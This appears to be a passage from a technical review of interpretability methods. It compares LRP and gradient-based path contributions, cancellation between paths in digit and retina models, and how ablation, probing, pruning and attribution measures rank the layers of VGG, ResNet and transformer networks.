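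For channels, the correlation of 0.53 is far higher than the alternatives achieved, but those alternatives were weak. Adding two LRP scores gives a high result even if only one of the channels matters, whereas a joint contribution requires both. Multiplying the scores would have been a stronger baseline, because the product is high only when both channels are relevant. For clusters, joint relevance was only slightly better than removing both sets.

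The choice of LRP rule also limits what these experiments can detect. In the convolutional layers, Xiong and colleagues used the positive-only rule, which ignores negative inputs, so the results cannot show one convolutional channel inhibiting another. Sixt and colleagues found that, with this rule, the division of relevance among channels becomes almost independent of the later layers. If that happens between two distant layers, the joint relevance of two channels at the same position is close to the product of their separate scores and contains little information about which channel feeds which.

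### The contribution of a complete path

Liu and colleagues define path contributions with gradients instead of LRP. The word "path" can be confusing in this context, because *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses it for the series of images between the baseline and the actual image. Liu and colleagues use a straight line for that series, and a path in their method is a chain of units. Its contribution is

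C = ∫₀¹ (∂a_L/∂a_L₋₁) × … × (∂a₂/∂a₁) × (∂a₁/∂a₀) × (da₀/dα) dα

where a₀ is a pixel, a₁ to a_L₋₁ are the activations of the hidden units along the path, a_L is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. At each point along the line, the formula multiplies the rate at which the pixel changes by the gradients of all the connections on the path. The integral adds up the results.

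In the toy network with baseline 0, the second branch is active only for the last third of the way from 0 to 1. The path that skips both blocks contributes 1, and the path through block 1 alone contributes 2. The path through block 2 alone has a gradient of 1 over that last third, so it contributes 0.33. The path through both blocks has a gradient of 2 over the same third, so it contributes 0.67. These values match the LRP shares but, as with conductance, they may not match in a real network.

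Summing path contributions gives several of the attributions from the section on dividing a prediction. The contributions of all paths from one pixel sum to its Integrated Gradients share, those of all paths through one hidden unit sum to its conductance, and those of all paths through a channel sum to its CODEC contribution. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) had already introduced a mathematically equivalent definition of a path's contribution and required the contributions of the paths from an input to sum to that input's influence. Liu and colleagues extend this requirement to every way of grouping the paths, a property they call hierarchical completeness. This lets them compare the positive and negative totals for units, connections and paths on the same scale.

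A small example from their paper shows how opposing paths can hide a unit's role. Two inputs, a and b, feed the output d directly. A third unit, c, computes the product of a and b and inhibits d, so d = a + b − ab. With a = 1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero, the output is 1. The table compares path contributions with path patching, which replaces the input to one path with its baseline value and leaves the other paths unchanged.

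| Path | Contribution | Effect when all other paths are intact | Effect when all other paths are patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a to c to d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b to c to d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b to d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **−1** | **3** |

The contributions along the two paths from unit a cancel, so its total contribution is zero. Yet setting a to zero would raise the output from 1 to 2. Removing a unit can therefore change the network's output even when the unit's total contribution is zero.

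Path patching counts the product either twice or not at all, so its effects do not add up to the output. The path contributions do, and in this example they equal the Shapley values, which average each path's effect over all combinations of intact and patched paths. The two measures differ in our toy network, where the second branch switches on only if it receives both the original signal and the output of block 1. Each path through that branch has a Shapley value of 0.5, but the path contributions are 0.33 and 0.67.

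### Finding the strongest paths

Calculating one path's contribution is easy, but a network has too many paths to do this for all of them. Liu and colleagues find the strongest ones by building paths from the input one layer at a time and setting aside those that cannot be among the strongest. They first work backward from the output to calculate, for every unit, the largest product of gradients that any path from that unit to the output could have. Multiplying a partial path's product by the value for its last unit gives an upper limit for every full path that begins with it.

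For example, if a partial path has a product of 2 and its strongest continuation has a product of 3, no complete path built from it can contribute more than 6. If the program has already found a complete path that contributes 7, it can leave this partial path for later. The program always extends the partial path with the highest limit, and it accepts a complete path once its contribution is at least as large as every remaining limit. In practice, the program calculates a separate limit for each step between the baseline and the image and adds these limits together, because a path can be strong at one step and weak at another.

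In a 12-layer fully connected network, the search found the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. It is not guaranteed to be fast in other networks, because the limits may be too high to rule out many paths.

Joining the most important units in each layer is a much worse way to find the strongest paths. In a three-layer network, Liu and colleagues had to examine about 10,000 times as many paths as they wanted to find when they used this approach, and about 100 times as many when they picked the most important connections instead. This is good evidence that scores for single layers are a poor guide to the strongest paths, at least in that network.

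Less than 0.1% of the paths in the three-layer network were enough to account for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the connections and nearly 10% of the units in a layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is only 13 units. An explanation in terms of paths may therefore be much longer than one in terms of units, even if it uses a smaller fraction of the network.

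### A silent unit in a digit classifier

Liu and colleagues studied cancellation in a handwritten-digit recognition network with three hidden layers of 128 units each and no convolutions. They looked for a unit in the first hidden layer that was often active and often important, but whose activation did not reliably predict its contribution. The unit they chose was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3".

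The unit had little overall effect on images of a 3 because the positive and negative contributions of its paths to the output almost exactly cancelled. Many of its 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths were strong, and their positive and negative contributions were about as large as in cases where the unit had a big overall effect.

To find out how common this was, Liu and colleagues calculated a cancellation factor for every unit in the first hidden layer and every combination of digit and logit. The factor is the sum of the absolute contributions divided by the absolute value of their total. In the opposing paths example at the start of this section, it is 16/4 = 4. Dividing a unit's contribution among its 16,384 paths gave factors roughly three times as large as dividing it among its 128 connections to the next layer. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave nearly the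 same distribution of factors.

Dividing contributions more finely can never lower the cancellation factor. If a connection contributes 2, splitting it into paths that contribute 5 and −3 raises the absolute sum from 2 to 8, while splitting it into 1 and 1 leaves the sum at 2. Any network with weights of both signs should therefore show some increase when contributions are divided by path instead of by connection. The size of the increase is informative, but it doesn't show that training produced the cancellation or that the network's predictions depend on it.

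Liu and colleagues also patched the unit's 100 strongest paths one at a time, while switching varying sets of other first-layer units to their baseline values. The average effects on images of a 3 were close to the path contributions. Patching all the positive paths together, or all the negative ones, also changed the output by about as much as their contributions predicted, so the opposing contributions correspond to real effects on the output.

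### Channel paths in a model of the retina

Liu and colleagues examined only one convolutional network, a three-layer model of the mouse retina. It uses short clips of natural movies to predict the firing rates of 36 ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. Each of its two convolutional layers has 16 channels, and a fully connected layer produces the predictions. Summing the contributions over all positions gives 16 × 16 = 256 channel paths for each cell.

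For one cell at the peak of its response, Liu and colleagues compared these paths with the cell's instantaneous receptive field. This is the gradient of the predicted firing rate with respect to the movie, so it shows which changes in brightness would raise or lower the predicted rate at that moment. The sum of the patterns for three of the 256 paths had a correlation of 0.95 with this receptive field. The result describes the model more than the real cell, because the model's prediction had a correlation of 0.57 with the cell's recorded firing rate.

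For this cell, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones and became active when excitation peaked. Liu and colleagues suggest that inhibition sharpens the response instead of suppressing it continuously. The contributions of the 16 channels in each layer could not have shown this pattern, because each one combines opposing paths into a single number.

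Cancellation occurred in all 36 cells. The median cancellation factor was 6.2 (range 2.7 to 12.8), and inhibitory paths supplied 45% of the absolute total. The paths also tended to rise and fall together in a few recurring combinations, four of which typically explained 82% of the variance. These combinations were more similar within a cell type, such as cells that respond to increasing light, than between types. Because the calculation did not use the cell types, this similarity is some evidence that the combinations reflect what the cells do.

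### Dependence on the baseline and the propagation rule

Path contributions depend on the baseline, and path relevances depend on how LRP divides relevance. The toy network shows how much these choices can matter. The LRP rows use the three rules for residual additions that Otsuki and colleagues compared.

| Method | Skips both blocks | Block 1 only | Block 2 only | Both blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
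| Path contribution, baseline 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Path contribution, baseline 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| LRP, in proportion to absolute values | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| LRP, equal halves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, everything through the branch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Changing the baseline from 0 to 0.5 raises the share assigned to the path through both blocks from 17% to 27%. The shares vary much more between LRP rules, and the last rule assigns the whole prediction to a path that ranks only third under the first.

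In the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues compared a black baseline with gray, white and the average image. The positive and negative totals for the silent unit changed little, and the lists of its strongest paths usually overlapped by more than 80%. On a few images, however, almost all of the unit's paths changed sign. The unit was more active on these images than on one baseline but less active than on the other. In the retinal model, the median cancellation factor was 6.2 with the average image, 6.4 with black and 8.2 with gray. Cancellation therefore seems fairly robust to the choice of baseline, although its exact size varies.

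### What remains untested in large convolutional networks

Researchers have not yet shown that these findings hold for complete paths in a large convolutional network. The correlations that Xiong and colleagues report for VGG-16 cover pairs of layers. In the small MNIST network, the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.45 when they added a third layer. They did not test a ResNet, where the result would also depend on the rule for skip connections.

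The largest model that Liu and colleagues analysed was a vision transformer. They grouped its paths by whether each path passed through or bypassed the attention heads in two chosen blocks, rather than following individual units. Paths through a head in both blocks had a small total contribution, again because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled out.

VGG-16 has about 2 × 10³¹ chains of channels through its 13 convolutional layers, even if each channel is counted once rather than at every position. That is about a thousand times as many paths as in the largest network that Liu and colleagues searched. Treating a whole channel as one step also makes the search harder, because tight limits are difficult to calculate when the channel's units can have different gradients and effects on the next layer. It is therefore unknown whether a few paths dominate the predictions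 of a VGG or ResNet, or how much of the activity in their layers cancels before it reaches the output.

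## Whether the measures agree

VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 are useful for comparing the measures because separate groups have deleted, reset and probed their layers. The results appear to conflict. When Veit and colleagues deleted any single layer of their network, accuracy fell to chance, as if every layer were essential. Zhang and colleagues could reset the upper layers one at a time with little loss of accuracy, as if training those layers hardly mattered. Richter and colleagues probed a VGG-16 and found that accuracy stopped improving at about the eighth of its 13 convolutions, as if the later layers did nothing.

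### Why the VGG results are compatible

A single layer can produce all three results. Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs, and one of its late layers receives two channels, with values of (3, 1) for a cat and (1, 3) for a dog. The trained layer swaps the channels, and the final classifier uses the second output as its score for "cat" and the first as its score for "dog". Suppose also that the layer's initial random weights were already close to a swap, with input weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for the first output and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second.

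| Change to the layer | Cat photo: "cat" and "dog" scores | Dog photo: "cat" and "dog" scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 100% |
| Reset to initial weights | 2.6 and 1.2 | 1.4 and 2.8 | 100% |
| Deleted | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 0% |

Deleting the layer ruins accuracy because the classifier then associates each channel with the wrong animal. (With 128 channels in no matching order and ten classes, one would expect chance accuracy rather than 0%.) Resetting the layer is harmless because the channels stay roughly in the positions the classifier was trained on. A probe is equally accurate before and after the layer because it learns its own mapping from channels to animals.

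Richter and colleagues likewise describe the late layers of VGG-16 as processing the signal and maintaining its quality without improving it. In a ResNet-34, by contrast, the signal bypasses most of the late blocks. A probe curve can therefore be flat either because the layers maintain the signal or because the signal bypasses them. We would expect deleting those layers to be harmless only in the ResNet.

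Two resetting experiments also appear to conflict. Masarczyk and colleagues significantly damaged a VGG-19 by resetting the layers past the point where its probe curve levels off. But they reset those layers together, whereas Zhang and colleagues reset layers one at a time and found that layers which tolerate this usually do not tolerate being reset together. In the example, one reset shrinks the gap between the two scores from 2 to 1.4. Resetting ten such consecutive layers would shrink it to 0.06.

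The example shows how the results could coexist, but the studies used different networks, so the results may not coexist in any one network. Veit and colleagues used a VGG with the same number of channels in every layer, unlike the standard VGG. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs without batch normalization or weight decay, and their VGG-16 had an error of 11.0%, compared with 6.7% when they used both. Richter and colleagues trained for 60 epochs.

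*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) applies two measures to the same VGG-style network. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy rose until the eighth convolution and then changed little, but the first convolution ranked as the most important layer for accuracy in a Shapley value analysis. The paper leaves the details of that analysis to a later publication. The two results are compatible because every later layer depends on the first convolution, even though a classifier given only its output performs poorly.

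### The toy network under each measure

The table lists the earlier sections' scores for the toy network's two blocks. Some scores are for the single input x = 1, and others are for a small set of inputs.

| Measure | Block 1 | Block 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the logit when skipped | 3 | 1 | Block 1 |
| Fall in the logit with the mean output | 2 | 0.5 | Block 1 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 0.5 | Block 1 |
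| Fall in the logit when re-initialized | 2.5 | 0.3 | Block 1 |
| Criticality, ignoring noise | 1.56 | 0 | Block 1 |
| Sensitivity to small weight changes | 4 | 9 | Block 2 |
| Information kept by the branch | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | Block 1 |
| Improvement in a linear probe | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| Change in the representation (1 − CKA) | 0 | 0.02 | Block 2 |
| Conductance of the branch, baseline 0 | 2.67 | 1 | Block 1 |
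| Activation × gradient of the branch | 4 | 1 | Block 1 |
| LRP, equal halves at each addition | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| LRP, everything through the branch | 4 | 4 | Equal |

Block 1 scores higher on eight of the 13 measures, but several of the measures are variants of the same test, so their results are not all independent. Among the exceptions, block 2 is more sensitive because its weight multiplies a signal that block 1 has already tripled, and CKA ignores rescaling, which is all that block 1 does to these inputs. Even among the measures that rank block 1 higher, the ratio between the two scores ranges from 1.3 to more than 8, so they differ widely on how much more block 1 matters.

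### Benchmarks of layer rankings

Perturbing every layer in turn gives a direct ranking but is slow for large networks. Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023) tested in *SAFER* whether scores that are faster to compute can predict that ranking. They trained small networks to separate two classes of points in a plane, with 2 to 6 layers or blocks and 8 to 128 units per layer. Every network reached an accuracy of about 100%. In each layer, they then set random weights to zero, added Gaussian noise to all the weights, or made large changes to a few of them. In sequential networks, they also perturbed the activations in these ways. For each kind of perturbation, they ranked the layers by the damage it caused and treated this as the true ranking.

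They compared ten criteria, most of them adapted from methods for attributing predictions to pixels. Each criterion uses at most 256 unlabelled examples and scores individual weights, so the scores within a layer have to be combined into one number. Suppose layer A has four weights, each with a score of 1, and layer B has two weights with scores of 3 and 0.

| Reduction | Layer A | Layer B | Rankings exactly right, average |
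|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 3 | 36.1% |
| Mean of absolute values | 1 | 1.5 | 37.1% |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 2 | 3 | 38.2% |
| Largest absolute value | 1 | 3 | 39.8% |

The sum does worst because it favours layers with many weights. Taking the largest value works best, though the differences are small. A fifth option, the best-performing percentile, reached 38.6%.

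The choice of criterion made a much bigger difference. The results in the next table use the largest value as the reduction and are averaged over the three weight perturbations. GradCAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher powers of the gradient. Gradient variance measures how much the gradient changes when noise is added to the weights.

| Criterion | Sequential | Residual | Residual with stochastic depth | Transformer |
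|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 33% | 33% | 28% | 0% |
| Gradient | 68% | 36% | 29% | 0% |
| Weight × gradient | 68% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53% | 33% | 28% | 0% |
| GradCAM++ | 59% | 69% | 42% | 13% |
| Gradient variance | 36% | 54% | 24% | 13% |

The test is strict, since swapping two neighbouring layers counts as a failure just as reversing the whole order does. Even so, if a network is equally likely to have any number of layers from 2 to 6, guessing gets the full order right about 14% of the time. The plain gradient works well in sequential networks but gets the order right in barely a third of residual ones. These tiny networks classify points, so the percentages may not hold for image classifiers.

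Yvinec and colleagues also applied the criteria to convolutional networks. They removed 20% of the units from a ResNet-8 trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining it, using one criterion to decide how many units to remove from each layer and another to decide which ones. For dividing the cuts among layers, the gradient gave the best average accuracy, 63%, compared with 53% for IDGI, a refinement of Integrated Gradients. For choosing units within a layer, IDGI did better, with 77% compared with 42% for the gradient. A criterion that works well for comparing units therefore won't necessarily work well for comparing layers.

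One experiment used the rankings to decide how many bits to use for storing each layer's weights in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With an average of 4 bits and the compression method PowerQuant, accuracy was 63.4% when every layer got the same number of bits, 73.1% when IDGI set the numbers, and 41.4% when weight size did. With an average of 6 bits, the choice of criterion usually mattered much less. Under two other compression methods, accuracy was between 74.2% and 74.9% for all criteria with SQuant, and between 73.3% and 74.8% for all but one with DFQ. The exception was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the weights. It gave 65.3% with DFQ, compared with 73.9% for equal numbers of bits, so a bad ranking can lower accuracy even under milder compression.

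Which measure works best also depends on the type of disturbance. The gradient was the best criterion for deciding how much to prune each layer, but the worst for choosing which layers to protect from random memory errors. Yvinec and colleagues point out that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, while a memory error can make a weight enormous.

*LAYA* (2025) tests layer attributions in convolutional networks more directly. Its method combines the outputs of several layers using learned weights, which can also serve as relevance scores. In one experiment, removing the layer with the largest weight lowered the network's confidence by 0.69 on average, compared with 0.70 for the layer ranked first by activation times gradient and 0.69 for Integrated Gradients. The three methods usually picked the same layer, but the two gradient-based methods agreed better than the learned weights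 did with the full ranking from removing each layer in turn. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Agreement about the top layer is therefore weak evidence that two methods rank the other layers similarly.

### Information within and across layers

A measure can predict ablation damage within each layer but fail to predict it across layers. Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective units mattered less than others. Experiments with fully connected networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that this result arose partly from analyzing units from different layers together.

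These experiments measured the mutual information between each unit's output and the class, then removed units in order of that information. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing the least informative units generally did less harm than removing random ones, and removing the most informative did more. When the ranking covered all layers of an MNIST network, removing the least informative units did more harm than random removal. Most of these units were in the first layer, where they detected general features that the second layer depended on. The second layer's units carried more information about the class, but many of them carried the same information.

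Four invented units show how the relation can reverse:

| Unit | Information about the class | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit A | 0.2 bits | 6 points |
| Layer 1, unit B | 0.4 bits | 8 points |
| Layer 2, unit C | 1.0 bits | 1 point |
| Layer 2, unit D | 1.2 bits | 3 points |

In each layer, removing the more informative unit does more damage, but across all four units the correlation between information and damage is −0.81. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Within layers, selectivity behaved much like mutual information, but the relation was weak in networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalization. No experiment of this kind covered convolutional networks.

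Single-unit information also misses units that work only in combination. If the class is 1 when exactly one of two binary units is active and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely, each unit alone carries 0 bits about the class, even though the two together determine it.

### All 35 choices of three layer groups

Researchers sometimes use relevance scores to choose which layers to retrain. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested such a choice against every alternative and withdrew an earlier version's claim that the layers with the largest gradients on misclassified images are the best to retrain.

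The network was a ResNet-18 that made 453 errors on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Pasichnyk divided it into seven groups: the first convolution, its batch normalization, the four residual stages and the final classifier. The gradient was largest in stage 3, the first convolution and stage 2. Retraining only those three groups for 30 epochs removed a net 7 errors, which looked like a modest success.

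There are only 35 ways to choose three of the seven groups, so Pasichnyk ran the same procedure on all of them. The results ranged from 18 fewer errors to 20 more, and the combination chosen by gradient ranked 11th. A random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. The batch normalization group, which ranked sixth of seven by gradient, was in each of the three best combinations.

The gradient ranking was still partly informative. Retraining combinations that included stage 3 removed 6.2 errors on average, while retraining those without it added 1.4. The worst combination was stage 1, stage 4 and the classifier, all of which ranked outside the top three by gradient. Pasichnyk concludes that the gradient is better for identifying layers to leave alone than for finding the best ones to retrain.

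The exact rank may not be reliable, because the whole range is less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Two repeats with the combination selected by gradient gave similar results (7 and 8 fewer errors), but another combination removed 22 errors in an earlier experiment and only 9 in this one. A ranking can also be stable without being useful. The gradient measure selected the same three groups in a network trained with a different algorithm, Adam, but retraining them there added 2 errors.

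### Pruning layers and retraining

Layer pruning is a practical test of relevance. Engineers remove the lowest-scoring layers, retrain the rest and measure the accuracy. If accuracy recovers, the removed layers were replaceable, but the original network may still have relied on them. In the cat and dog example, deleting the layer makes every answer wrong, but retraining the classifier would restore 100% accuracy because it could learn the new channel order.

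*Layer Pruning with Consensus* (2024), which ranks layers by combining several similarity measures, reports that removing layers cut the computation of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 by about 75% and lowered accuracy by 0.17 points. *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective* (2024) uses CKA alone and reports removing around twice as much computation as other criteria, with a gain in accuracy.

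In *Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning*, Sadaqa and Liu (2025) compared four criteria for scoring the blocks of a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100: the average size of a block's weights, the squares of its batch normalization scales γ, the rank of its feature maps, and the product of its weights and gradients. For each criterion, they first used it to prune channels, then removed the lowest-scoring blocks and retrained the network. Before pruning, the network had 859,000 weights and an accuracy of 71.28%.

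| Criterion | Accuracy, one block removed | Accuracy, two blocks removed | Weights left, one block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 69.48% | 69.19% | 804,000 |
| Batch normalization scale | 69.87% | 69.68% | 744,000 |
| Feature map rank | 70.67% | 70.11% | 604,000 |
| Weight × gradient | 69.64% | 69.60% | 800,000 |

Feature map rank gave the best accuracy and the smallest network, but this is poor evidence that it ranks blocks best, because the channel pruning had already produced four different networks. The accuracy loss from removing a second block is more informative. It was largest with feature map rank (0.56 points) and smallest with weight times gradient (0.04). Sadaqa and Liu report a single accuracy for each setting and did not compare the criteria with random choices, so differences this small may be noise.

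*Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) includes a random baseline. At each step, its method produces one network with fewer filters and another with fewer layers, then uses CKA to decide which to keep. Choosing between them at random gave similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 for much of the process. Random choice began to reduce accuracy once 56% of the computation had been removed from a ResNet-32 and 70% from a ResNet-56, while the CKA method could remove more before accuracy fell. Retraining seems to compensate for poor choices until the network has little spare capacity left.

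Without retraining, the choice of layers should matter more. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that removing the modules that changed their input least beat random removal in 37 of 46 comparisons, by 5.3 points on average. The advantage depended on the network. In DINOv2, the similarity between input and output was at least 0.93 at every layer, so the ranking barely distinguished the layers, and the number of modules removed mattered more than which ones.

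Similarity is still an imperfect substitute for measuring the damage. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared layer rankings based on similarity and on damage in three language models on ten tasks, and reported that similarity misjudged a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases. If any difference in rank counts as a misjudgment, that figure exaggerates the problem, because two rankings of 28 layers can agree closely and still put few layers in exactly the same position. The paper did find some correlation between similarity and damage.

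### What can change a ranking

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. Under stated assumptions, *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* derives the mismatch between gradients, removal effects and weight changes in transformers from how gradients flow along the skip connections. The pattern depends on the architecture, so it may not hold in a ResNet. Other disagreements come from the conditions of the experiment.

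How well two measures agree can depend on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) trained transformers with ten seeds and compared each component's gradient with the damage from removing it. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing a sequence and 0.27 for sorting one. With one seed, the correlation was −0.18, so a researcher who trained only that network would have concluded that components with larger gradients tend to be less important.

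A layer's measured contribution also depends on the dataset and the class. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on three classes of CINIC-10, probes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 9, compared with layer 17 when they trained it on all ten. Even with the same set of classes, the results can vary with the input. Skipping block 1 of the toy network does three times as much damage as skipping block 2 at x = 1, but only twice as much at x = 2. At x = 0.5, skipping block 2 does no damage. The ablations of VGG-19 showed that differences between classes can be just as large.

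Attribution shares depend on the reference input, or baseline. Changing the toy network's baseline from 0 to 0.5 kept the two branches in the same order but shrank the gap between their conductances by more than half.

Summing scores within a layer favours large layers, as the benchmark by Yvinec and colleagues showed. Width can also change what the layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues found that probes on VGG-16 reached the 95% threshold at layer 8 with a quarter of the usual number of channels, and at layer 7 with the usual number or twice as many. In ResNet-34, the threshold was at layer 20 for the standard network and layer 24 for both the narrow and wide ones. In another set of their experiments, it was at layer 21 for the standard network, so a difference of one layer is probably too small to interpret.
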